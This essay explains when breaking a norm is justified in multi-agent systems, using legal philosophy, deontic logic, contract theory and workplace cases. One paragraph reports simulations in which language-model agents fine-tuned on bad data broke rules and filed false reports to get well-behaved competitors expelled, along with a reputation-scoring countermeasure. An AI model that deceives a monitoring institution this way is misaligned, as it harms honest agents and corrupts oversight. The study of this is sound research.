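# Justified norm violation by agents in situations their rules did not foresee

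## Norms, constraints and violations in groups of agents

A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do in given conditions, and which the agent is able to break. A violation is justified when the agent's reason for it is good enough that no penalty is due. Lawyers and moral philosophers have argued for centuries over when breaking a rule is right. Computer scientists took up the question when they began to build programs that act for different owners in a shared environment, because the people who write rules for such programs cannot foresee every situation.

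*Institutional AI* (2026) traces the computing side of the subject to the "social laws" of Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz (1995), which are constraints that a designer imposes on a group of agents to prevent coordination failures while leaving each agent some local freedom. This work led to normative multi-agent systems and electronic institutions. Normative multi-agent systems represent their norms explicitly so that programs can reason about them. Electronic institutions are software that admits agents, fixes which messages they may exchange and penalises those that break the rules.

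### Agents and the rules they share

*Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) uses the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge's definition of an agent. An agent operates without direct intervention by others and has some control over its actions and internal state. It reacts to its surroundings, takes the initiative and interacts with other agents. Both a person and a program that bids in auctions fit this description. A multi-agent system is an environment, physical or digital, in which several agents, human or artificial, pursue their own goals. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "institution" for whatever body or program monitors, enforces and maintains the system's norms.

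Road traffic is the familiar example of a group of agents with norms. Newer groups consist largely of software. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) cites marketing agents that run on language models and compete for attention on social media, and MoltBook, a platform where people's personal agents interact with one another.

Norms come in three basic kinds, which logicians abbreviate with letters: obligations (O), prohibitions (F, for "forbidden") and permissions (P). Take the British rule that motor vehicles must keep to the left side of the road. Let α stand for keeping left and ¬ for "not". Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2013), in *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems*, give the equivalence that connects the three kinds:

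Oα ⇔ F¬α ⇔ ¬P¬α

An obligation to keep left is equivalent to a prohibition on not keeping left, and to the absence of any permission not to keep left. However, Oα (α is obligatory) does not imply α. A driver who must keep left can fail to do so, and she then violates the obligation.

Most norms govern acts, even when their purpose is to achieve some state of affairs. "Do not walk on the grass" is meant to keep the lawn healthy, but Derakhshan and colleagues give good reasons for not making the lawn's health itself the duty. People can seldom foresee all the effects of what they do, but they can easily tell whether they are on the grass. A duty to keep the lawn healthy would also have no natural limit, so a conscientious visitor might feel obliged to water and weed it. The drawback of a norm about acts is that following it does not always serve its purpose, and a visitor can sometimes break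 it without harming the lawn.

### From a general rule to a penalty

According to *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, a survey of the field edited by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), a complete norm specifies who it applies to, what act it concerns, in what circumstances, and whether the act is obligatory, permitted or prohibited. The traffic rule, for example, obliges any driver on a British road to keep left.

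A general rule that drivers on a road must keep left does not by itself oblige any particular person. When a driver pulls out of her garage onto the road, she meets the rule's condition and acquires a concrete obligation to keep left. This step is called detachment. Slavkovik and colleagues find that it involves two judgements, and they assign both to the institution. The first is whether the facts meet the rule's condition, for example whether a supermarket car park counts as a road. The second arises when applicable rules conflict, as when a police officer waves the driver into the right-hand lane, and the institution must decide which instruction prevails. Nobody can say whether she has broken a rule until the institution has made these judgements.

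Software can assign obligations to agents automatically. Derakhshan and colleagues describe a rule base for an online auction. Under one of its rules, the buyer who has made the highest bid must pay that price once the auction has ended. A program monitors events (a new bid, an arrival, the passing of a deadline). When an event makes a rule's condition true, the program assigns the obligation to whichever agent holds the relevant role, then tracks whether that agent has fulfilled or violated it.

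Some norms also require exact timing. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) gives the example of a duty to block the main road within five units of time after detecting an earthquake. If the duty begins at time 2, an agent complies only if it starts and finishes the job between times 2 and 7. The duty to keep left has no such deadline and applies for as long as the driver is on the road.

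Officials, cameras or the other agents may monitor for violations, but none of them is reliable. Ye and Steinhardt ran simulations in which language-model agents competed for social media users, chatbot customers or fish in a shared lake, and could report one another for breaking the rules. Any report led to the immediate removal of the agent it named. Half of the agents ran on a model that the researchers had trained further on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Those agents broke more rules, and in the social media and chatbot settings they also filed false reports against competitors, so the system expelled well-behaved agents nearly as fast as violators. A better design kept a running score of each agent's reliability and counted repeated false reports more and more heavily against it. This halved the rate of wrongful removals while keeping the rate of rightful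 ones the same. Any scheme that treats violations differently according to their reasons will have to work with similarly imperfect observations.

The last step is the sanction, a cost that the institution or other agents impose because of the violation. Sanctions may be formal, like fines and imprisonment, or informal, like ridicule and disapproving looks. Derakhshan and colleagues separate sanctions that deter from sanctions that repair. A tax fine should be heavy enough to cancel what the evader gained, while a library fine only compensates the library for a late book, and may even leave it better off if no other reader wants the book. Sanctions also help observers learn the norms. In the test environment *NormGym* (2026), a newcomer joins a community without being told its norm, and has to infer it from how the others behave and the penalties it sees them incur. A violation that draws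 no visible response looks to such an observer like permitted behaviour.

### The locked gate and the fine

A town that wants to keep cars out of its park can block the entrance with a locked gate or bollards, or it can leave the entrance open and fine the drivers who use it. Blocking the entrance is regimentation, which means designing the system so that agents cannot perform the forbidden action. Fining drivers is enforcement, which leaves the action possible but detects and responds to violations. Some theorists hold that a rule nobody can break is not a norm. The survey by Andrighetto and colleagues draws the same contrast with public transport. Some metro stations have ticket barriers, while on many trains anyone can board and an inspector may check tickets. The survey adds that a determined passenger could break through a barrier, so the barrier prevents most violations but does not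 make them impossible. In software, regimentation can be much closer to absolute because the designer can leave the command out.

Regimentation works far better for prohibitions than for obligations, because disabling an action is easier than making an agent act. Derakhshan and colleagues observe that a designer may leave an outside agent only one available action, and the agent may still do nothing. A central barrier on a motorway comes close to regimenting the rule that drivers keep to their own side of the road. On a country lane, the same rule depends on police, courts and the good sense of other drivers.

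One system can use both constraints and norms. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) works through how a designer might choose between them, using the example of an office building on a summer afternoon. An agent for the electricity grid asks for a 120 kW cut in demand between two and four o'clock, and the building operator's agent proposes letting the chilled water run three degrees warmer. A program checks every command before it is carried out. It predicts that the top floor would reach 27.5 degrees, or 28.5 at the upper end of its error margin. Occupied rooms may not exceed 28 degrees, so the program blocks the command. It allows a milder proposal, with some cooling beforehand, that comes out at 27.9 degrees. The program does not block commands for exceeding the building's carbon limit. Instead, auditors later check the limit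 against meter readings, and an agent that repeatedly exceeds it loses reputation and may eventually be excluded.

Ghoroghi justifies the split on practical grounds. Overheating does immediate harm to people who are not party to the bargaining, and the program can check for it in seconds. The carbon emitted in one afternoon is small and hard to forecast. The example is hypothetical and its error margin is illustrative, but it shows a drawback of regimentation. A drifting sensor could make the checker block a harmless command, so the design includes an appeal to human adjudicators.

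### Closed and open systems

The more designers know in advance about a system, the more they can rely on removing forbidden actions. In a closed system, every possible state can be listed and checked. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, grant that removing the forbidden actions may be entirely adequate in such a system, and even provably so. Software can search a model of the system and confirm that no sequence of permitted actions ends in a bad state, though this proof covers only the states in the model.

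An open system has no such list. Its members and their circumstances change, and different people build the members for different purposes. Derakhshan and colleagues contrast a system for settling motor insurance claims between a few partner companies, whose participants all know one another, with systems that any agent able to connect may join. A single agent may also move between groups with different norms. In *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance*, van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2013) imagine a search-and-rescue robot that joins hastily assembled teams. One team may require it to announce each room it has searched before moving on, and another may let it shift rubble only under human supervision. Its builders cannot build in either rule because they do not know which team it will join next.

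Openness also changes who controls how far agents follow norms. Boella and colleagues report a classification of artificial societies by Paul Davidsson and Stefan Johansson, who concluded that whoever designs and owns the environment can largely determine this in closed societies, while more open societies must rely on the owners and designers of the individual agents. Roads are open in this sense, because the highway authority neither builds the cars nor chooses the drivers. It also does not know in advance what will be lying in the road.

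### Why agents bother with norms

Driving on the left is useful when everyone else does it, because drivers can then predict where oncoming cars will be. Driving on the right would work equally well if everyone did that instead. Derakhshan and colleagues call such rules coordination norms and note that in normal circumstances no agent gains by breaking one.

Other norms have to hold against temptation. Everyone is better off if all pay their taxes than if nobody does, and each person is better off still if the others pay and she does not. The standard model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without any agreement beforehand, to cooperate or to defect. Bench-Capon and Modgil use these payoffs, with the first player's number given first:

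| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the second player defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The first player does better by defecting in both cases, and the same reasoning holds for the second, so two self-interested players end with 1 each. Their total of 2 is the lowest in the table, and they could have had 6 by both cooperating.

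A norm of cooperation backed by a sanction can make cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does. If the penalty for defecting is more than 2, a defector receives less than 3 (5 minus the penalty) against a cooperator and less than 0 (1 minus the penalty) against another defector, whereas cooperating would yield 3 and 0. If monitors catch only half of all defections, the penalty must exceed 4 to have the same effect on average. Repeated play can achieve some of this effect without an institution. A player using Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, which punishes a defection one round later.

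The Prisoner's Dilemma is more useful for calculation than for describing how people behave. Bench-Capon and Modgil cite reviews of experiments with related games about dividing money, one of which covered 131 examples. None of the experiments found subjects behaving as the theory of purely self-interested players predicts. Still, the game isolates the temptation to break a norm, which matters when interpreting violations. Where a norm only coordinates, self-interest normally favours compliance, so a car on the wrong side of the road suggests a mistake or some unusual reason. Where a norm restrains temptation, greed is enough to explain a violation, so an agent that claims a better motive has more to prove. Tit-for-Tat ignores motive, so it responds to a partner who defected to deal with an emergency in the same way as it responds to a cheat.

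### Good reasons, bad reasons and the same act

Slavkovik and colleagues describe two driverless taxis that each break a 50 km/h limit. A speed camera would record the same violation for both, although one is speeding on a dry, empty road to arrive sooner and the other is carrying a passenger in a medical emergency.

Justified and unjustified violations differ in their reasons, which other agents cannot tell from the act alone. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (Singh and Singh, 2023) considers a self-driving car that crosses to the wrong side of the road and afterwards says it did so to avoid a collision. Others can check whether a collision really was imminent, and whether the car estimated at the time, rightly or wrongly, that it was. They can also ask whether crossing was wise even so, since in heavy traffic it might have risked several head-on crashes to prevent a minor bump. Each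 test needs information that a passing driver does not have and that the car's owner may prefer not to share.

An agent that can break a norm can do so for good or bad reasons. The other agents and the institution have to judge which, partly from the violator's own account, and an agent that cheated has a strong incentive to give the same account as one with a good reason.

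## Why rules written in advance do not cover every situation

When agents have a good reason to break a rule, it is usually because the people who wrote it could not foresee every situation and include the right answer for each. Rule writers leave some situations out of their models altogether. They also use words whose application is unsettled, or clear words that sometimes produce the opposite of what the rule is for. Separate norms can conflict, and circumstances change after a rule is written.

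In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a legal rule that illustrates most of these problems. It forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have tested it against harder cases ever since.

### An ambulance at the bollards

A town can make Hart's rule against vehicles in the park physically impossible to break by putting bollards across the entrance. In *When and How to Violate Norms*, Bench-Capon and Modgil imagine that a visitor then has a heart attack in the middle of the park. The ambulance cannot get past the bollards, so the visitor may die because of a measure meant to keep visitors safe.

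The town might even have had a mathematical proof that the bollards made the park safe. Suppose the designer describes the park only by whether a vehicle is inside and whether a vehicle has hit someone. At the start, neither is true. The only possible changes are that a vehicle enters, or that a vehicle already inside hits someone. The bollards keep vehicles from entering, so neither change can happen, and the designer has proved that no vehicle will ever hit a visitor.

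In this model, collisions are the only harm, so proving that there will be none also proves that the park is safe. Suppose the model gains a third feature, whether a visitor is ill, and two more events: a visitor may collapse, and a crew whose ambulance is inside the park may treat her. The park can now reach a state in which a visitor is ill, no vehicle is inside, and the bollards prevent an ambulance from entering to treat her. The original theorem still holds, since no vehicle hits anybody, but it no longer guarantees safety. Rechecking the proof would not have revealed the problem, because the designer had not described this state.

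If the town used a fine instead of bollards, the ambulance driver could still enter the park, although Bench-Capon and Modgil point out that the threat of a penalty makes her less willing to. The town could also fit bollards that ambulance crews can unlock. A designer could imagine an ambulance in a park, and one who has heard the example can easily provide for it. But the designer then has a proof about a larger model, which may lack some other feature.

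### What counts as a vehicle

Hart used the rule "no vehicles in the park" to examine the word "vehicle". He argued that a general word must have standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not communicate at all. It also has what he called a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instances and lack others. His examples were bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Logic cannot settle whether the rule covers them, because deducing "no roller skates" from "no vehicles" requires someone to have already decided that roller skates are vehicles. Invention and nature also keep producing new variants, so a park keeper today must decide whether the rule covers electric scooters and delivery robots.

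Real courts face the same problem. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly took the example from *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). In that case, the Supreme Court held that an aeroplane was not a vehicle under a federal law against moving stolen vehicles across state lines.

Officials cannot remove the difficulty by looking at how a word has been used in the past. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of teaching notes, supposes that every past case concerned something that normally runs on land, has four wheels and can carry a person. An official who defined the word by these features would ban wheelchairs and let helicopters land. To avoid that result, she has to go beyond the word and consider what the rule is for.

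The philosopher Friedrich Waismann named the general problem "open texture" in 1945, and Hart later brought the term into legal theory. Waismann asked what people would say of a cat that grew to a gigantic size. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* lists two more of Waismann's cases, a friend who disappears and gold that is radioactive. In each case, a familiar word becomes hard to apply. Margalit's *Open Texture* summarises the argument that no set of rules can determine how an empirical term applies in all possible situations, because nobody can envisage all of them.

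Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already disagree about how many grains make one. A term with open texture may be clear for everything that exists today but become unclear when something new appears. A town council that defines "vehicle" to settle the case of bicycles and roller skates makes its rule less vague, but a later invention could still leave it unclear whether the rule applies.

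Philosophers disagree about where the openness comes from. Ogleznev (2023), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, attributes it both to the nature of concepts and to conditions that nobody foresaw. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for failing to separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. If the openness came only from ignorance of the future, better forecasting would steadily improve definitions, but on Ogleznev's view some openness would remain however good the forecasts became.

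### Clear words and a bad result

An ambulance is plainly a vehicle, so a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly applies to it. Following the rule in an emergency would defeat its purpose, but redefining "vehicle" to exclude ambulances would also let their drivers use the park as a short cut.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller built his 1958 reply to Hart on cases of this sort. He imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without asking what purpose it serves. Schauer finds the truck a slightly poor example, because a truck fixed to a pedestal has arguably stopped being a vehicle. He prefers Fuller's other example, in which a station forbids sleeping on the premises to stop people from living there, and a passenger nods off late at night while waiting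 for a delayed train. The passenger is physiologically asleep, so the wording of the rule clearly applies.

The older literature has similar cases. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf discussed a surgeon who performs an emergency operation in a town that forbids drawing blood in the streets. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, which a New York court decided in 1889, Elmer Palmer had killed his grandfather, whose will left him property. The majority and the dissenting judge agreed that the statute on wills, read literally, gave Palmer the inheritance, but the majority refused to let him have it.

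Schauer accepts that such conflicts are real but rejects Fuller's conclusion. Fuller's truck is a good counterexample only because it is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought the rule against vehicles prohibited it. Words keep their meaning from one occasion to the next, so a reader can know what a rule requires before asking whether the result is sensible. I find nothing in Fuller's examples that counters this argument.

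An agent can recognise that a rule covers its case but that following it would be a mistake. Rule-writers often accept some cases like this so that the rule can rest on a condition anyone can check, such as whether someone is walking on the grass.

### Norms that conflict and norms that go out of date

Two clear, sensible norms can be impossible to follow together. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes a vaccination centre during the COVID-19 pandemic, where software agents manage the freezer, the bookings and the patients' data. Staff must vaccinate the elderly and vulnerable first, but they must also avoid wasting doses, which spoil soon after thawing. If one thawed dose is left and no priority patient can come in time, the two duties conflict.

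The drafters can anticipate this clash, and the scenario already allows an exception to the priority order when following it would waste a dose. But regulations also forbid the physician to vaccinate close relatives, and a relative may be the only person available before the dose expires. Whether this conflict would justify breaking the regulation is a separate question. The conflict arises from the combination of norms, so a drafter who examines each norm alone will miss it. Fifty norms form 1,225 pairs to check, and some conflicts involve three or more norms.

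Norms at the same centre can go out of date. A new variant of the virus may make it urgent to vaccinate a different group, and new safety data may count against giving one manufacturer's vaccine to certain patients. The health authority can amend its policy, but until it does, staff and software work under a policy based on outdated facts.

### Why listing exceptions does not finish the job

Bench-Capon and Modgil hold that no list of exceptions to a rule will be exhaustive, though they grant that the law handles many awkward cases by adding exceptions. For example, the rule "No vehicles except ambulances" does not apply to ambulances, so a crew that drives one in does not violate it.

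Researchers in artificial intelligence met the same difficulty with a simpler rule, that birds fly. Penguins, ostriches and kiwis do not fly, and neither does a bird that is dead, has a broken wing, or has its feet set in concrete. Someone can always think of another exception to add to the list.

If *n* yes-or-no features matter to a decision, they can combine in 2ⁿ ways, so each additional feature doubles the number of possible situations. Three features give 8 situations, ten give 1,024 and twenty give 1,048,576. A committee working around the clock would need about two years to consider each situation in the last case for one minute.

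A defender of written rules can fairly reply that nobody drafts this way. An exception for emergency vehicles depends on one feature and applies whatever the other nineteen are, so a single phrase covers 524,288 situations. Priority rules shorten the list further. Lawyers prefer a specific rule to a general one, a later rule to an earlier one, and a rule from a higher authority to one from a lower. A program can likewise infer that a bird flies, and a more specific rule can override that inference when new input identifies the bird as an ostrich.

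This reply refutes the crude version of the argument, that covering many situations takes equally many clauses, but difficulties remain. General wording reintroduces open texture, because someone must decide whether a private car carrying a doctor is an emergency vehicle. Priority rules can also conflict. Suppose a town admits ambulances to one park in 2010 and closes all its parks to all traffic in 2020. The ambulance may enter if the more specific rule takes priority, but not if the later one does.

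The last and most serious difficulty is that the designer may not think of every relevant feature. The figure of 2ⁿ counts only combinations of the *n* features she has thought of. Compact drafting helps her deal with those combinations but not with features she has missed, and a priority rule can rank only the rules that somebody has written.

### Equity and incomplete contracts

Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book V, chapter 10) that laws have to be general, but on some matters no general statement is correct in every case. The lawgiver therefore provides for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle attributed these errors to the variety of human affairs, not to the law or the lawgiver. When a case does not fit the law, his remedy, which translators call equity, is to correct the law by supplying what the lawgiver would have said if present.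 He compared equity to the flexible lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bends to the shape of the stone.

The test gives a firm answer for the ambulance, because it is hard to imagine a town council keeping one out. The answer is less firm for roller skates, because the councillors might well have disagreed about them. The answer also depends on who applies the test. A driver in a hurry can easily persuade himself that the council would have made an exception for him. Aristotle's equitable person, by contrast, takes less than his share even when the law is on his side.

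Economists have explained similar gaps in contracts. They call a contract incomplete if it does not say what the parties must do in some circumstance that matters, and they usually attribute the gaps to bounded foresight, drafting costs and private information. Bounded foresight means that the parties do not think of everything, which is the same problem Aristotle described.

Two parties may sensibly leave an event out of a contract even when both foresee it, because drafting a clause costs money. Suppose a clause would cost £500 to negotiate and would save £100,000 in an event that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The expected saving is £100, so the parties do better without the clause. Leaving it out is not evidence of carelessness, but an agent who later faces the event may suffer a large loss.

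Private information can keep a clause out of a contract even when the clause would be easy to write. A supplier and a buyer might both like to suspend deliveries if the supplier's costs double. But if only the supplier can see those costs, it can claim they have doubled whenever it wants to escape the deal. The parties may then prefer an unconditional promise, even though both know it will sometimes be the wrong one. People who write public rules have the same reason to omit an exception if nobody could check whether those who claim it qualify.

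Some economists doubt that unforeseen events matter as much as this account implies. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole (1999) showed that under certain conditions, parties who cannot describe future events in advance can still do as well as if they could. They must foresee the possible payoffs, and they fill in the descriptions later. It is plausible that two firms could foresee the payoffs if they know roughly what a deal might be worth, but much less plausible that a designer could after leaving out a whole kind of harm, as the designer of the bollards did.

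### Rules in workplaces

Work-to-rule protests are evidence that written rules fall short in practice. In these protests, employees do exactly what the regulations and their job descriptions require, and nothing more. The political scientist James C. Scott (1998) describes one such protest at Caterpillar, the heavy equipment maker, in *Seeing Like a State*. Workers went back to the procedures the engineers had specified and gave up the quicker methods they had developed on the job, knowing that this would slow the work and lower its quality.

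Employees who work to rule follow written procedures to the letter in order to cause delay. If the procedures fully described good work, following them would do no damage, so the tactic shows that the organisation depends on things its rules leave out. It is weaker evidence that employees need to break rules, because much of what they withdraw is effort and initiative that no rule forbids, and because they may choose the slowest reading of any rule that allows several.

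*Inevitable violations?* (Catino, 2026) describes an earlier study of shunters at British Rail, the workers who coupled wagons together. The rules forbade them to stand between two wagons while either was moving. However, many couplings were too short to connect when the buffers between the wagons were fully extended, and the best way to join them was to stand in the gap while the wagons eased together. Shunters therefore routinely broke a rule written to stop the buffers from crushing people, and some died after a slip or a moment's inattention.

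Catino's own research covers two Italian cases, one of which is the promotion of judges. A 2006 reform required the judiciary's governing council to choose court presidents and chief prosecutors on merit, using a large file on each candidate. A commission of six had to derive about 30 indicators from each file, and it received 1,050 applications between 2014 and 2018. But factions within the judges' association settled the appointments by bargaining, and the council often ignored the files. The formal procedure was nearly unworkable, but bargaining did not serve the reform's purpose either, because faction membership counted more than merit.

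From the two cases Catino infers that violations are most likely where a rule fits the work badly and the staff dislike it, and that compliance is highest where the rule fits and the staff support it. He calls the analysis provisional, with good reason. Both cases came to his attention through a disaster or a scandal, he reconstructed them from documents, interviews and press reports, and he had no comparison group of similar workplaces where people followed the rules. Catino makes a good case that punishing individuals leaves the cause of such violations in place, but his study cannot show how often breaking a rule turns out well.

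A person who sets a rule aside may also fail to foresee the situation. Shortly before midnight on 30 August 2023, a train travelling at about 100 km/h killed five maintenance workers on the track at Brandizzo, near Turin. The procedure required the traffic controller to authorise the work, through a form that staff dictated over the telephone. The system was slow, late work brought financial penalties, and crews elsewhere also started early. That night the controller refused permission in three calls, but the head of operations let the crew begin anyway. A train had just passed, and he may have taken it for the last one. He did not know that another, unplanned train was coming, but the authorisation rule covered that situation.

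## Exceptions, justified violations, excuses and protest

An ambulance crew that drives into the park does not violate the rule "no vehicles except ambulances". If the rule is "no vehicles", the crew has to admit a violation, but it can offer a justification by arguing that breaking the rule was right because a visitor was dying, and that it therefore deserves no fine. If the town accepts the justification, it can grant a waiver, recording the violation but reducing or dropping the sanction.

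People call both outcomes exceptions, and the crew may escape a fine either way. But the outcomes differ afterwards in what the town's records show and in what the crew still owes to other people.

### Records, apologies and compensation

An institution has no violation to record when a norm did not apply, but when it waives the penalty for a violation, it records the violation and the agent's reason. If a town waives the fine for forty ambulances in a year, the council can see from these records that it has good grounds to reword its rule, and an auditor can notice that one driver claims far more emergencies than the rest.

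The distinction also affects who has to produce evidence. Criminal lawyers separate the elements of an offence from the defences to it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* describes one account on which the difference is procedural. The prosecution must prove every element of the offence, but it need not disprove a defence such as duress (acting under a threat) if there is no evidence of one. If a speed limit applies only when there is no emergency, the institution has to show that there was none. If the limit also applies in emergencies, but an emergency can justify breaking it, the institution only has to show the driver's speed, and the driver has to bring up the emergency.

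Suppose a woman promises to meet a friend "unless I am ill", and then falls ill. She does not break her promise by staying home. If she promises without conditions, and leaves her friend waiting because she stops to help an injured stranger, she breaks the promise for a good reason, and most people would still expect her to apologise to her friend.

Someone who justifiably violates a rule may also have to pay for the damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, a 1910 Minnesota case, a ship stayed tied to a dock during a storm and damaged the dock. Keating (2005), in *Property Right and Tortious Wrong in Vincent v. Lake Erie*, notes that the shipowner acted reasonably but still had to pay. Lawyers disagree about why. The dock owner's property right may have kept enough force to require payment even though the emergency overrode it, or damaging the dock may itself have been a legal wrong.

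International law makes a similar distinction for states. A state can defend an otherwise unlawful act by citing special circumstances, for example that a captain entered foreign waters because he had no other way to save his crew. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments* distinguishes such defences from the conditions that must hold before any question of wrongdoing arises. A United Nations commentary on international organisations adds that these circumstances do not end the obligation. The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) restore the duty to comply once the circumstance has passed and leave open the question of compensation for material loss. By the same reasoning, a taxi that speeds to a hospital must slow down again after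 dropping off its passenger.

Even if one norm did not apply to an act, others still may. For example, a crew with permission to enter the park may still owe the town for a flower bed it crushed needlessly.

### How logicians represent exceptions and violations

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, needs to represent both situations without confusing them. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, use a set of rules for holiday cottages:

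1. A cottage must not have a fence.
2. If it has one, the fence must be white.
3. A cottage by the sea may have a fence.

Rule 3 is an exception to rule 1 in the sense that rule 1 does not apply by the sea, so the owner of a fenced seaside cottage does not violate it. Rule 2 makes no such exception, so an inland owner who puts up a white fence complies with rule 2 but still violates rule 1 and has to pay any fine for the violation.

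Rule 2 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which states what ought to happen if someone has violated another obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples: a reader who returns a library book late must pay a fine, and someone who has hurt a friend should apologise.

Logicians represent exceptions like rule 3 with defeasible rules, which apply unless a more specific rule overrides them. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, discusses the philosopher John Horty's example from table manners. Diners should not eat with their fingers and should put their napkins on their laps, but they should eat asparagus with their fingers. Being served asparagus overrides the rule about fingers, but the rule about napkins still applies.

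A logic that only ranks situations from better to worse gets this example wrong. Nobody eats with their fingers in the best situations overall, but everybody does in the best situations with asparagus. The best situations overall therefore contain no asparagus, so under this logic nobody ought to be served any. Parent avoids this by ranking situations twice, once by how ideal they are and once by how normal they are. Tan and van der Torre (1995) had already proposed separate rankings of this kind in *DefDiode*. In Parent's version, a diner who eats asparagus by hand does not count as violating the general rule, because she complies with the more specific rule that overrides it.

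Some researchers treated contrary-to-duty obligations in the same way, so that the duty to have a white fence displaced the duty to have none. Prakken and Sergot reject this because the logic can then no longer express what the inland owner did wrong. Later writers call this problem "drowning". Van der Torre and Tan (1995), in *Cancelling and overshadowing*, say that another norm can cancel an obligation, whereas a violation only overshadows it. Governatori and Rotolo (2006), by contrast, treat a contrary-to-duty obligation as a special kind of exception. However, they give duties of repair their own logical connective, so they too need a way to distinguish a white fence inland from a fence by the sea.

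### Chisholm's puzzle

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 how hard it is to represent what someone ought to do after a violation. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, present his puzzle as four sentences, which amount to the following:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
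3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

Let g stand for "Jones goes", t for "Jones tells them" and → for "if … then". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives the most natural translation:

1. Og
2. O(g → t)
3. ¬g → O¬t
4. ¬g

In standard deontic logic, lines 1 and 2 together imply Ot, so Jones ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming. Lines 3 and 4 imply O¬t, so he ought not to tell them. An axiom of the logic rules out being obliged both to do something and not to do it, so the four formulas are inconsistent, even though the English sentences seem consistent.

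Rewriting line 2 or line 3 can remove the contradiction, but the rewritten line then follows from another line, whereas none of the English sentences follows from the others. If line 2 becomes g → Ot, it follows from line 4, because the logic counts any conditional with a false condition as true. If line 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from line 1, because ¬g → ¬t is true whenever Jones goes.

The trouble is that standard deontic logic only divides situations into ideal and non-ideal, and has no way to represent one bad situation as better than another. Later systems rank them. For Jones, the order from best to worst is:

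1. He goes and tells them.
2. He goes without telling them.
3. He stays at home and does not tell them he is coming.
4. He stays at home and tells them he is coming.

The formula O(t | g) means that t holds in the best situations where g holds. With this ranking, Jones ought to go; given that he goes, he ought to tell them; and given that he stays at home, he ought not to tell them. These three statements are consistent.

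The ranking alone does not determine which concrete obligation Jones has now. One kind of detachment starts from the fact that he is not going, which implies that he ought not to tell his neighbours he is. Another starts from his duty to go, which implies that he ought to tell them. A logic that allows both brings back the contradiction. Starting from the facts is more useful for an agent choosing its next action, since telling the neighbours that he is coming would now mislead them. But the logic must also preserve Jones's duty to go, or it could not represent his failure to help them.

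Adding times to the obligations solves some versions of the puzzle. Someone who promises on Monday to help a friend on Friday ought to help by the end of Friday, and ought to apologise afterwards if they did not. Adding times does not solve the cottage case, because an inland owner with a white fence complies with one rule and violates another at the same moment.

Complying with a contrary-to-duty obligation does not justify the original violation. Prakken and Sergot discuss a well-known puzzle in which people ought not to kill, but anyone who does kill ought to do it gently. Someone who kills gently complies with the second norm but has still violated the first.

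### Justification, excuse and explanation

Suppose a driverless taxi breaks a speed limit. If its passenger was having a heart attack, the taxi has a justification. If its map showed a higher limit, it has an excuse, which means that it is not to blame even though the violation was not right. If its software gave more weight to arrival time than to the fine, that is an explanation, which shows how the violation came about but not that the taxi was right or blameless.

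Ferzan (2011), in *Justification and Excuse*, notes that justifications and excuses both come after an admission or finding that the person committed the offence. Institutions have good reason to respond to them differently. If a taxi was justified in breaking a rule because its passenger was sick, other taxis may follow its example, but if a taxi is excused because its map was wrong, its operator should correct the map.

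The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the legal philosopher John Gardner, gives counterexamples to both parts of the familiar account that a justified person denies doing wrong and an excused person denies being responsible. Someone who harms an innocent bystander to prevent a much greater harm may be justified, but he wrongs the bystander, who still has rights. Someone who shoots a stranger under a gunman's death threat may have an excuse but still be responsible, because he was able to respond to reasons and did so. If these examples are right, an agent can claim a justification while admitting that he wronged somebody.

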